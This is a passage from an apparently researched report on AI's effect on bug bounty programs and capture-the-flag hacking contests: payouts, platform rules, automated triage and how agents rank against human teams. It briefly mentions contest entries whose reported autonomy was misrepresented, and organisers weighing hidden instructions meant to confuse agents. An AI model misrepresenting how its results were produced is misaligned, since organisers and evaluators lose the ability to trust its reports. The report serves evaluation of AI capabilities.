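Microsoft's figures show a larger change. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* attributes a dramatic increase in reports in the second half of the year to AI. More people found flaws that Microsoft would pay for, but the average payment per eligible report fell from about $11,600 to $7,900. Microsoft had also widened the program's scope to cover open-source and third-party code, which brought over 300 additional reports and $800,000 in awards, according to ITPro's *Microsoft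 forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Without those reports, the number of eligible reports would still have risen by about 52%, and the average payment would have been around $8,600. These totals leave out the reports Microsoft rejected, so they don't show what share of all reports was valid either.

Payouts can also rise sharply without a surge in AI reports. Google paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024 and all before February 2026, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Google's open-source program is one of the few for which both the number of reports and the number rewarded are available. In 2025, 62 of its 192 reports (32%) earned a reward, according to heise online's *Google*. Some of the unpaid reports may still have been valid.

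### What researchers say about their use of AI

HackerOne surveyed 408 active researchers on its platform in summer 2026. Sprague told Zorz that 85% were building their AI skills, 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. Bugcrowd surveyed over 2,000 hackers in 2026. Azad writes in *Three years of AI innovation and hacking* that 82% of them said they used AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023.

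Based on these answers, most active bounty hunters very likely now use AI, but "use" covers anything from polishing a report to running a team of agents overnight. People who answer a platform's survey may also be more interested in new tools than those who ignore it.

The 68% figure describes where researchers direct their effort, and they may not succeed there. HackerOne's platform data offer only a loose check. The higher share of severe vulnerabilities in early 2026 is consistent with researchers moving to harder targets, but severity measures possible harm rather than difficulty, and a simple flaw can be critical.

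HackerOne also surveyed 111 security leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million, not all of them its customers. Of these leaders, 70% said confirmed findings were arriving faster than their teams could fix them. This is consistent with the platform's own records, which show that open valid reports rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62.

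### New rules for researchers and companies

SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused submissions after an influx of AI-assisted research. The software project curl ended its paid bounty. Most of the larger programs stayed open but made weak reports harder or less profitable to submit.

#### GitHub's two programs

In *Raising the bar*, GitHub welcomed AI tools but tightened its standard of proof to require a working demonstration of harm. It also replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk findings. On July 27, 2026, it then split its bounty program in two. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) sets out fixed payouts for a public program and higher ones for an invite-only VIP program. Researchers can qualify for the VIP program through any one of the routes in the last column.

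| Severity | Public program | VIP program | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub previously paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, and its new public rates are at least 50% lower at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Four medium findings now earn a total of $8,000 in the public program, and after that the VIP program pays almost as much for a single medium finding. The split therefore penalises someone who submits a few minor findings to each of many programs, as an automated system might well do. It does not penalise AI use itself, since a researcher who finds one critical flaw with an AI tool can qualify for the VIP program like anyone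 else.

The public program also requires a minimum Signal, HackerOne's average of points per report, although newcomers can send up to four reports first. If a report is about an issue on GitHub's published list of exclusions, GitHub closes it as "not applicable", which deducts 5 points from the researcher and can lower their Signal. Node.js's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes a stricter rule. The project used to allow newcomers a limited number of reports, but since February 19 researchers without a Signal score have had to contact its security team through a chat channel instead.

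#### HackerOne's terms for companies

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May 2026, apply to companies, people acting for a company, and anyone paid by a third party to take part, whether or not they use automation. Members must disclose the company's legal name and the people who use its account, but the terms do not require them to label AI-generated reports. The terms focus less on AI than pwnkit's account of them suggests.

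These terms exempt individuals who work together and individuals who use their own company only to collect bounties. The terms therefore apply to a consultancy that tests everything by hand, but not to an individual who runs an autonomous system.

Two clauses concern AI directly. Companies cannot use data from the platform to train AI models without permission, which would rule out the practice Bugcrowd described. They also need permission before entering confidential details, such as unpublished vulnerabilities, into another company's AI tools. That could restrict companies whose systems run on an outside developer's model.

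HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* requires individuals who run AI systems to have a person confirm each finding before submission, as XBOW did. pwnkit reports that a May revision added penalties for misusing AI: a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban.

Each program can set stricter rules. On May 6, 2026, pwnkit searched the policies of 590 HackerOne programs for words such as "scanner" and "automated". It classed 131 as banning automation, 198 as discouraging or limiting it, and 259 as not addressing it. Only two explicitly allowed it. A keyword search can misclassify a policy, and an old ban on noisy scanners may not have been written with AI agents in mind, but the result suggests that autonomous systems are permitted to test far fewer programs than HackerOne hosts.

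#### Identity checks and limits

Bugcrowd began requiring identity checks for the bounty programs it manages in May, and HackerOne did the same for its bounty programs between July and September. Both left their unpaid disclosure programs open to unverified accounts. Bugcrowd wanted to stop people from opening new accounts to evade penalties. Under Bugcrowd's March rules, ten invalid reports in a row trigger a review and possibly a 30-day suspension, and anyone caught farming submissions faces a permanent ban.

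Bugcrowd later limited how many reports an account with a poor record can have open at once. It also required all reports to be submitted through a browser, with a check that the sender is human. This interrupts a fully automatic pipeline at submission, but a person can still pass the check and submit a report that a machine wrote.

### Automated triage

The platforms also use AI to judge reports. HackerOne's agents close reports that are clearly spam, duplicate, informative or not applicable. By November 2026 they were handling nearly half of all submissions, according to Lee. A report goes back to a person if the researcher comments on its closure, and the program can reopen it. Lee wrote that the agents matched or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but HackerOne measured this itself and he did not publish error rates.

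Software companies are building similar tools for the next stage of review. Splunk's *AI scales bug bounty reports, product knowledge scales triage* describes an assistant that gathers evidence, checks it against the product's security rules and proposes a verdict, but stops if the proof is missing.

Automation has helped HackerOne keep up. Its triage throughput in October was about 2.4 times that of a year earlier, and it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Automation also complicates comparisons over time, because a change in the share of reports judged valid may now reflect a change in the agents that close reports. Sprague wrote that HackerOne now reviews reports from researchers with a strong record first, while others wait longer. The accepted reports in any recent month will therefore come disproportionately from established researchers.

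### Who leads the rankings in late 2026

HackerOne's 2026 publications on AI reporting cover volumes and rules but don't name the researchers at the top of its leaderboards. The best available description is the former security researcher's account from earlier in the year, in which mostly familiar freelancers were leading. That account can't show who led in November or December.

Even a complete list of names would reveal little about AI use. HackerOne ranks companies separately and labels their accounts, so an AI company should be recognisable, but an individual's entry has no such label. Sprague said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that nearly 90% of the platform's researchers use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. If that is right, most highly ranked individuals probably do too, but the ranking doesn't show whether the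 model drafted a few paragraphs or found every flaw.

### Whether people remain better at business logic

A business logic flaw lets someone abuse a process that works as its programmers intended. Sprague's examples in the Zorz interview include a refund process that a customer can exploit and an approval that someone can bypass. She argued that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw in bulk but less reliable at finding business logic flaws, because they depend on how a particular business operates. She declined to predict how long the human advantage would last.

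HackerOne has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells access to human researchers, and its evidence is weak. The 72% of researchers who named business logic as their fastest-growing category were describing their own work, and 85% of the same sample were building AI skills. Sprague cites rising payouts as a sign that people are doing work the models cannot, but the researchers who earned that money were mostly using the models, so the payouts don't show how much each contributed. She also told McKinsey that researchers were building AI tools to find deeper problems, "such as logic flaws".

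HackerOne's other statements are in tension with part of the claim. Sprague told Zorz that AI struggles when several seemingly harmless behaviours combine to let an attacker take over an account. In the April announcement, her chief product officer had said that AI was "increasingly exploiting complex attack paths and multi-step chains". Both statements could be true if AI handles technical chains well but handles chains that depend on business rules badly. HackerOne has not published results that show this difference.

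Better support comes from XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who has the opposite interest. He said in 2025 that flaws in an application's business rules were inherently difficult to validate automatically. A planted string can prove that an agent has read a forbidden file, but there is no equally simple test of whether a company meant to allow a particular refund. However, he was talking about confirming such flaws, and a system might find them and leave a person to confirm them. His statement also predates the models behind the 2026 surge.

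Sprague also argues that a crowd of people brings more variety than repeated runs of one model, which tend to miss the same flaws. The duplicates from AI scans of open-source code are some evidence for this. But the argument weakens as researchers adopt the same few models, and by her own figures nearly all of them have. A fair test would give autonomous systems and unaided people the same applications and compare the business logic flaws that the owners accept. Bounty records cannot provide this comparison because researchers choose their own targets and do not have to say how they found a flaw.

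## AI agents and human teams on the same capture-the-flag challenges

In the large capture-the-flag (CTF) contests of 2025, the best AI entrants beat most human teams but lost to the strongest. By May 2026, most of the leading teams in one large contest had added AI agents, which makes it harder to distinguish AI performance from human performance.

### Palisade Research's two tournaments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, partnered with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises and contests, to run AI tracks at two contests in March 2025. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe both events in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

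The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. To make it easy for AI systems to take part, the organisers let entrants solve every challenge on their own machines and aimed for a difficulty at which an earlier Palisade agent would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, and Petrov and Volkov report that they did so without human help. The best of them, CAI, made by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, came 20th.

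Alias Robotics spent about 500 hours building its agent, while an individual entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. Both agents solved 19 challenges. The individual's agent came 33rd, 13 places below the Alias Robotics agent, only because it was slower, as the contest ranked teams with equal solves by speed.

The best human teams were as fast as the agents, and credited their speed to years of practice with the standard techniques. The AI company Anthropic entered its model Claude, which started late. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at once, and together they kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes.

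The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was an annual event with 62 challenges of many kinds. CAI solved 20 and came 859th out of 8,129 teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with an outside server, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. CAI's final rank also understates its ability, because Alias Robotics stopped it after three hours. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was in 22nd place at that point.

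Petrov and Volkov used the second contest to estimate how hard a challenge AI could manage by comparing the agents' successes and failures with the time human teams had needed. They found that an agent had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took a median participant about one hour. The figure was about 1.3 hours when measured against the top 1% of human teams, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. Both figures are rough because Hack The Box starts the clock when a team first opens a challenge, so the times include any breaks and work on other challenges.

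The AI entrants were volunteers and may not have been the best systems available. Palisade invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, and none accepted. Alias Robotics applied without an invitation.

### How inactive teams change a percentile

Many teams register for a free online contest and then barely take part. Suppose 100 teams register and an AI agent comes tenth, which puts it in the top 10%. If 60 of those teams never solved a challenge, excluding them puts the agent in the top 25% of the remaining 40, even though it finished behind the same nine teams.

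Palisade's tournaments show the same effect:

| Agent and contest | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams with at least one solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20th | top 5.0% of 403 | top 12.7% of 158 |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859th | top 10.6% of 8,129 | top 21.5% of 3,994 |
| Palisade's agent using Claude Code, Cyber Apocalypse | 2,496th | top 30.7% of 8,129 | top 62.5% of 3,994 |

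The agent in the last row solved 5 of 62 challenges. It finished ahead of 69% of registered teams but behind most of the teams that solved at least one challenge.

The stricter count is also flawed, because it removes teams that tried hard and failed while keeping teams that solved one easy challenge and left. A percentile is therefore hard to interpret without the number of teams and the rule for counting them.

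### CAI in the Dragos industrial-systems contest

In October 2025 Alias Robotics entered CAI in a 48-hour contest run by Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems. More than 1,000 teams competed on 34 challenges, which included analysing malicious software and the network traffic of industrial equipment. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI led between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth. It solved 32 challenges. The top three human teams solved 33, and nobody solved the remaining one.

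Staff helped CAI by fetching the challenges, submitting the flags and giving it what they call "minimal hints", so they describe the run as automated but not fully autonomous. They also took every official hint, which lost it points, and stopped CAI after 24 hours.

The company attributes CAI's sixth place partly to this early stop. However, CAI had solved its last challenge after about 20 hours, and only two remained. No team solved one of them, and CAI had already failed at the other, even with human assistance. CAI might have solved the latter with another day, but that would only have tied it with the top three on challenges solved.

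Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also calculate that CAI scored its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the top five human teams did on average. That average includes one team that took more than 20 hours to reach the mark. Without that team, CAI's advantage in points per hour falls to 18%. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points about ten minutes after CAI, and the eventual winner reached it two hours after CAI.

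From this and four other contests, Alias Robotics concludes that Jeopardy-style CTFs have become "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". CAI's final ranks are less impressive than the peak ranks the company emphasises:

| Contest in 2025 | Teams registered | Best rank during the contest | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 403 | 6th | 20th |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd | 859th |
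| Dragos | over 1,000 | 1st | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 21st |
| NeuroGrid, AI teams only | about 155 | 1st | 1st |

A peak rank overstates how well a fast starter did because it records the entrant's best moment. The final ranks understate CAI's ability, since it stopped early in several contests and joined Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64. The company committed to long continuous operation only at NeuroGrid, where CAI's official opponents were other AI teams.

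### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box held NeuroGrid from November 20 to 23, 2025. Human-only teams and teams with AI agents had 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges, which covered nine fields and four levels of difficulty. The agents connected to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI models to other software. People supervised the agents, so the results for those teams measure people and agents working together. The figures below come from Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*.

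| | AI-augmented teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted a challenge | 120 | 958 |
| Solved at least one | 87 (72.5%) | 441 (46.0%) |
| Challenges solved by the best team | 32 | 36 |

Across all teams that attempted a challenge, the AI-augmented teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. The advantage shrank among stronger teams, while the advantage in speed grew:

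| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 | 1.4 (teams with a solve) |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

#### What the 3.2 means

Hack The Box calculated the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solve. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 5, so the average is 3.5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high.

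Hack The Box also reports simpler solve rates for teams that solved at least one challenge, 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. If these are average shares of the 36 challenges, AI-augmented teams in this group solved about ten each and human-only teams about six. Much of the 3.2 ratio therefore comes from the averaging method and from the 517 human-only teams that attempted a challenge but solved none.

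#### The strongest teams

The gap is narrower among the top 5% partly because strong human teams leave less room to outperform them. If they solve 60% of the challenges, a team that solves all of them does only 1.67 times as well. The top 5% is also a small group, with about six AI-augmented teams and 48 human-only ones if Hack The Box took the top 5% of active teams on each side.

The only team to solve all 36 challenges was human. There were three that no AI-augmented team solved, so the best human players could still do things that no supervised agent in this contest managed. But there were eight times as many active human-only teams, so an exceptional team was more likely to be among them. The AI team with 32 solves was presumably Alias Robotics, which won the AI ranking and a $50,000 prize with 41 of 45 flags. Both counts are four short of the total, and some challenges evidently had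 more than one flag.

AI-augmented teams had their largest advantage on medium challenges, where their solve rate was 3.89 times that of human-only teams. The ratio fell to 2.97 on hard challenges. It also varied by field, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. Hack The Box argues that creativity keeps elite human teams near parity in coding and reverse engineering, but its own ratios for those fields are 2.09 and 2.17, both higher than the 1.69 it gives for elite teams overall.

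#### Speed

The speed figures cover only teams that solved a given challenge, so they exclude time teams spent on challenges they didn't solve. SecurityBrief UK reported that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

Hack The Box does not explain how it kept AI tools out of the human-only teams. If some of those teams used AI tools, the comparison understates how much AI helped. The company advises employers to invest in both people and AI agents, and it sells training for both.

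### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

The next large Hack The Box contest shows how people and agents came to compete on the same side. The Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, held from May 15 to 20, 2026, was free to enter and open to company teams of up to 30 people. It had more than 50 challenges in 13 categories, according to Hack The Box's *HTB Global Cyber Skills Benchmark 2026 is here!*

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 accounts designated for AI agents, spread across 54 teams. These accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an AI agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75.

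Hack The Box acknowledges that this does not prove that agents improved the results. Strong teams may have been more likely to adopt agents, in which case the leaderboard would show agents mostly in good teams even if they added nothing. A large team is also more likely both to have someone who can set up an agent and to cover all 13 categories.

Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so at least eight of the 54 teams had an agent account they never used. To measure the effect of agents, the organisers would need to give them to randomly chosen teams, or at least compare teams with similar earlier results.

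The 4.6% share of points is a poor measure of what AI contributed. It would exclude any flag that a person got by asking a chatbot for a solution and then submitted from a human account. It would also include any flag submitted under an agent's name, even if a person had steered the agent closely.

Teams became faster over three years, and more of them solved every challenge. Two teams did so in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 26 hours into the contest in 2024, 16 hours in 2025 and 14 hours in 2026. AI probably contributed, but the challenges and the entrants also changed. The two improvements also came at different times, with most of the gain in speed in 2025 and the jump in complete solutions in 2026.

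### How much human steering helps

Final scores do not show how much of the work was done by people and how much by AI. To find out, the organisers of CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, required teams in its AI contest to submit their conversations with language models or complete records of their agents' actions. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this material. In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges and could choose how much to automate. All of them used AI, so there was no unaided human group for comparison.

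| Way of working | Teams | Average challenges solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People steered a model throughout | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Mixture of the two | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The mixed approach did best, but only three teams used it. There was also heavy selection, since only 38 of the 75 registered teams took part and only 22 submitted at least one valid solution. Xi and colleagues warn that the teams with more automation probably already had more experience. The scoring also gave half the marks for creativity and a bonus for autonomous systems, so solving as many challenges as possible was not the only reason for a team to choose a method.

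Results varied by type of challenge. The two autonomous agents solved no reverse engineering challenges, while the mixed teams solved 44% of theirs. On attacks against running programs, people steering a model solved 5% on average, agents 20% and mixed teams 27%, and three of the five challenges went unsolved.

The organisers rejected two solutions that a scoreboard would have accepted, after records showed how they were produced. In one, a team's script did the right calculations but then printed a flag that someone had typed into the code. In the other, a person told a supposedly autonomous agent which weaknesses to exploit. Such checks were especially important here because the challenge files included the correct flags.

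The records also show how little some people steered. Xi and colleagues examined 48 conversations from the first group and classed 29 as led by the model. In these, people mostly asked for a solution and stopped after about two exchanges. (A language model assigned the labels, and human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 they checked.)

#### Agents against people with the same models

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The researchers held a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and 95 participants, 41 of whom joined the study and received an AI assistant. Alongside the contest, they ran four autonomous agents, each with three versions of Claude that were also available in the assistant.

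The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second, using about four hours of running time and $95 in model fees. The agents were not official entrants, and each had up to three attempts at every challenge, with a larger budget each time. The result is still strong evidence that an agent can outperform most student teams that have access to the same models.

Tang and colleagues think people often held the models back. Most participants pasted in a whole challenge and asked for a solution. They typically ran the assistant's commands within seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of them. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. The choice of model mattered even more for the agents. With the weakest version of Claude, the best agent's score dropped from 4,900 to 1,100. In reverse engineering, people's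 solve rate was still about ten percentage points higher than the agents' average.

The new challenges also reduced the risk that the models had been trained on the solutions. Players often publish solutions after a contest, and AI companies may then train models on them, so a model can do well on an old challenge by reproducing its solution. Live contests usually avoid this problem, but the CSAW contest drew on existing collections of challenges. New challenges can still rely on familiar tricks, which helps experienced people as well as models.

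### Newer contests and tied scores

Agents have also won small contests outright. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes how a team using the agent of that name took first place in a four-hour contest at Florida State University in November 2025. It scored 215 points, and the best two human teams scored 205 and 200. Only 22 teams solved any challenges, and the researchers regard the result as proof that an agent can win but do not claim that it is generally better than human experts.

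Reports from 2026 are mostly the entrants' own:

- A team of agents that ran unattended for 24 hours solved 40 of 44 challenges at BearcatCTF and came 20th out of 362 teams, according to Claw Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*.
- In March the company Tenzai announced that its agent had ranked in the top 1% across several contests, as reported in SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026).

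Entrants have less reason to publicise a poor result, so these successes are probably better than the average result. An AI entrant came only 18th in the general division at the July finals of Codegate, an elite South Korean contest (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). All these events took place before August 2026, so the results don't cover models released since.

At picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's large contest for students and other learners, scores no longer separate the leading teams. Kearns, Jones and colleagues compared six years of results in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026). The first and fiftieth teams were 5,150 points apart in 2021, but in 2026 the top 50 all solved every challenge, and only completion time decided their order. The median time to a first solution for hard challenges fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five in 2026. The share of teams solving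 them rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18%.

Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most likely main cause, although they could not see which tools participants used for each challenge. Beginners also improved sharply. Nearly half of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years. A high rank at picoCTF now mainly shows that a team finished quickly, whether its members understood the solutions or an agent supplied them.

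## AI use in elite hacking finals and contests on real products

DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosts what many players consider the most prestigious capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. In 2025 an AI agent helped a team win part of the contest's final, and by 2026 contest organisers were deciding whether to ban, limit or welcome AI. At Pwn2Own, where entrants attack real products, AI helped produce more entries in 2026 than the organiser could schedule.

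### The DEF CON CTF

#### 2025

In April 2025 the hardest contests were still too hard for a model working alone. Anthropic entered Claude in the online DEF CON qualifier and in PlaidCTF, another difficult contest. Claude solved no challenges in either, though only weeks earlier it had solved 19 of 20 at AI vs. Humans.

Twelve teams reached the August final, which was mainly an attack-and-defence contest. It also included LiveCTF, a livestreamed knockout tournament in which a player from one team races a player from another to solve a challenge. The organisers aim for challenges that top players can solve in under an hour.

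The team Blue Water won LiveCTF with an autonomous agent running in the background. According to SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), an account by a player from another finalist team, the agent solved three of the five challenges in Blue Water's matches. In one match, Blue Water's player kept working on a challenge after the agent had submitted the flag. Some players felt that using the agent was close to cheating, but the rules allowed it.

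The livestream makes this result easier to check than most, but Blue Water published few details of its setup. The SRLabs player rewatched the recordings and concluded that the agent was based on Devin, a commercial AI software engineer, and that about ten copies ran at once. Blue Water's player was working on the same challenges at the same time, so nobody can tell how many matches the team would have won without the agent.

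LiveCTF suited AI because its challenges were short enough to fall within the range Petrov and Volkov had estimated for agents that spring. AI contributed less to the rest of the final. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that language models were a major help with two challenges but not particularly useful for the others. Blue Water finished second overall.

#### 2026

The winners of the previous four finals took over as organisers in 2026, so they wrote the challenges instead of competing. They allowed AI in the May qualifier as long as people led the work. A joint Brazilian team of about 73 people declared its approach as "HumanLedAi" and came 28th out of 686 teams after solving 20 challenges.

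CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), written by members of that team, describes two challenges in which agents played very different roles. The first was a radio recording with a hidden message. An agent found that the tones fitted a grid of 32 frequencies, a false lead that the team followed for some time. When people ran out of promising ideas, they had agents try combinations systematically, but none produced readable text. Another team's solution later showed that the message used a much finer set of close to 256 tones.

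The second challenge consisted of photographs of paper strips printed with network data. Team members copied the data by hand for much of the night, but the strips omitted the login token the team needed. One member realised that a checksum in the surviving data could narrow about 4.3 billion possible tokens to 34,800 if the team knew the exact second the server had replied. The team's first two guesses for that second were wrong. Another member then asked an agent to infer it from other timestamps, and its answer led to the flag.

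In the second case, AI supplied one step of a solution that people had largely worked out. However, two examples can't show how much AI contributed to the team's 20 solves. The "human-led" label was the team's own, and a submitted flag doesn't show whether a person or an AI found it.

Blue Water won the August final with 578,103 points, 27% more than the runner-up. The team included nine Georgia Tech students and researchers. One of them, Kevin Stevens, built a service for a new rule that let teams recover some of the points they lost when opponents stole their flags. Blue Water probably used agents again, given its LiveCTF win the year before, but Georgia Tech's account of the win doesn't mention AI or the rules on its use.

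Smaller contests at the same conference had their own rules on AI use. In *The Fine Print*, OWASP encouraged contestants to use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, while AI Village's *HalCTF* describes a contest in which agents had to work on their own once a run began. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a security company, won a 50-hour car-hacking contest against 83 teams and solved every challenge within 25 hours. The company credited both AI analysis and expert judgment, but did so in a press release that also promoted its technology.

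### A guest agent at Codegate

An AI agent from the Korean university KAIST came 18th in the general division at Codegate's July 2026 finals. It competed as a guest on the same problems as the human contestants. Its contribution is easier to measure than that of Blue Water's agent, which shared a score with the team's human player at DEF CON. Any use of chatbots by the human contestants at Codegate would still make it harder to compare the agent with unaided humans.

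Placing 18th in the Codegate finals is also harder than placing 18th in an open contest, because the finalists had already beaten other teams to qualify.

### Bans, separate divisions and contests about AI

LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, banned generative AI from its 2026 final. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* rules out agents, chatbots and code completion but permits machine translation. The organisers had considered allowing only free models, or allowing chatbots but not agents. They chose a full ban because it was easier to understand and because free models might soon be able to solve the challenges too.

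The organisers announced that they would trust players to follow the AI ban rather than enforce it, since a determined player could always run a model on their own computer. Ten teams with 80 members competed in person for eight hours, and the winners beat the runners-up by 1,843 points to 1,829. EPFL (2026) quotes several players who enjoyed the ban but no critics, and players who disliked the rule may have stayed away.

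Other organisers tried to detect AI use. RITSEC's 2026 contest banned it, and sylvie (2026), one of the organisers, designed several challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. If a team solved one suspiciously fast, the organisers examined its other submissions and asked for written explanations. They also required teams to submit flags immediately, so that no team could explain a burst of solutions by claiming to have saved them up. A team using AI could still avoid suspicion by waiting half an hour before submitting.

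Policing a contest can take a lot of work. The organisers of BYUCTF, another 2026 contest, excluded 65 teams before they could settle the top ten, which delayed the final scoreboard for days. According to *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams to Get a Top 10*, an organiser's write-up, some of these teams had shared flags or used several accounts, so the total does not measure AI use alone.

UMassCTF (2026) avoided a general ban by offering a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one for players who wanted a traditional contest. Both divisions used the same challenges. The organisers rejected monitoring software and hidden instructions meant to confuse agents, which they considered invasive and counterproductive.

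The 2026 iCTF, an international contest for school and university students, introduced challenges about AI agents, which made up 16 of the 39 challenges in the high school division. Anthropic funded that division's cash prizes. The ACTION Institute (2026), which announced the results, did not specify whether contestants could use AI to solve the challenges.

### Whether online rankings still measure skill

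Debono (2026), who works for OtterSec, a security company that sponsors contests, argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that rankings in Jeopardy-style contests increasingly measure a team's "token budget rather than skill". (AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text.) He points out that a team either solves a challenge or does not, so once AI can solve nearly all of them, teams differ mainly in how many agents they can afford to run and how lucky those agents are.

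The 2026 contest at BSides San Francisco, a security conference, is good evidence for this view. In 2025 only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 of 688 teams solved them all, and speed decided their order. Include Security reports that the top ten teams had automated the whole process. According to Shapira's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (2026), the winner, Veria Labs, solved all 52 challenges by running several models on each one while another model passed useful discoveries between them.

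Include Security's author finished fifth in 2025, playing alone. In the 2026 contest, the author used a $100-a-month Claude subscription, giving Claude a one-line instruction for each challenge and steering it occasionally. The author solved almost every challenge this way but did not reach the top ten, and estimates that they would have finished about 75th without AI.

Debono also worries about beginners, who used to learn by attempting a challenge, failing and studying someone else's solution. If their rivals get the answer from a model within minutes, beginners who still learn this way drop down the rankings and may lose the motivation to continue.

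The best counterargument is that difficult challenges still separate teams. Suppose a contest has 40 easy challenges worth 50 points each and two hard ones worth 500 each. If every leading team's agents solve all the easy ones, each team has 2,000 points. A team whose members also solve one hard challenge has 2,500, and one whose members solve both has 3,000. The easy challenges no longer affect the order, but the ranking still rewards exceptional skill. If agents learn to solve the hard challenges too, these teams all tie.

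Include Security judged in April 2026 that the most difficult contests had not reached that point. AI alone could not solve most challenges at DEF CON or hxp, another elite contest, so the ones it failed to solve still decided the winners. Players told the company that models performed worst on poorly documented software and in fields with few published solutions. However, AI could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges by December 2025, and models have improved since April.

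DEF CON's final also gives some support to this argument. Blue Water won in 2026 after coming second three years in a row. Such consistent results would be surprising if luck and computing budgets alone decided the outcome. But the final is mostly attack-and-defence, so it is weak evidence about online Jeopardy contests.

Players can also argue that automation is a skill. At BSides San Francisco, anyone with an ordinary AI subscription could solve most challenges, but reaching the top ten required a well-engineered system. Shapira, a player, accepts that building such a system is a real but different ability, and expects contests to split into unrestricted and human-only events.

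Players disagree about how serious the problem is. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax surveyed CTF players and found that about 80% saw no issue with using AI, though challenge writers were more troubled. But LakeCTF's organisers wrote that nearly everyone agreed there was a problem and that every team in their final wanted something done. Elite finalists have more to lose from a devalued ranking than people who play to learn, which may explain some of the difference.

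Debono has the stronger case on open online contests of easy to medium difficulty, where full scores and ties are now common. The evidence does not support extending his conclusion to the hardest finals, and he accepts that the most talented players can still stand out on very hard challenges.

Debono opposes a simple ban and favours challenges that measure how well a solution works. In June 2026 he ran one in which teams analysed a shooting game and wrote programs to play it against each other. Teams could use AI but still had to choose a strategy that would beat the others. He concedes he does not know how to apply this idea to web security or cryptography. OtterSec has offered $100,000 to organisers who want to try new formats.

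### How contests on real products work

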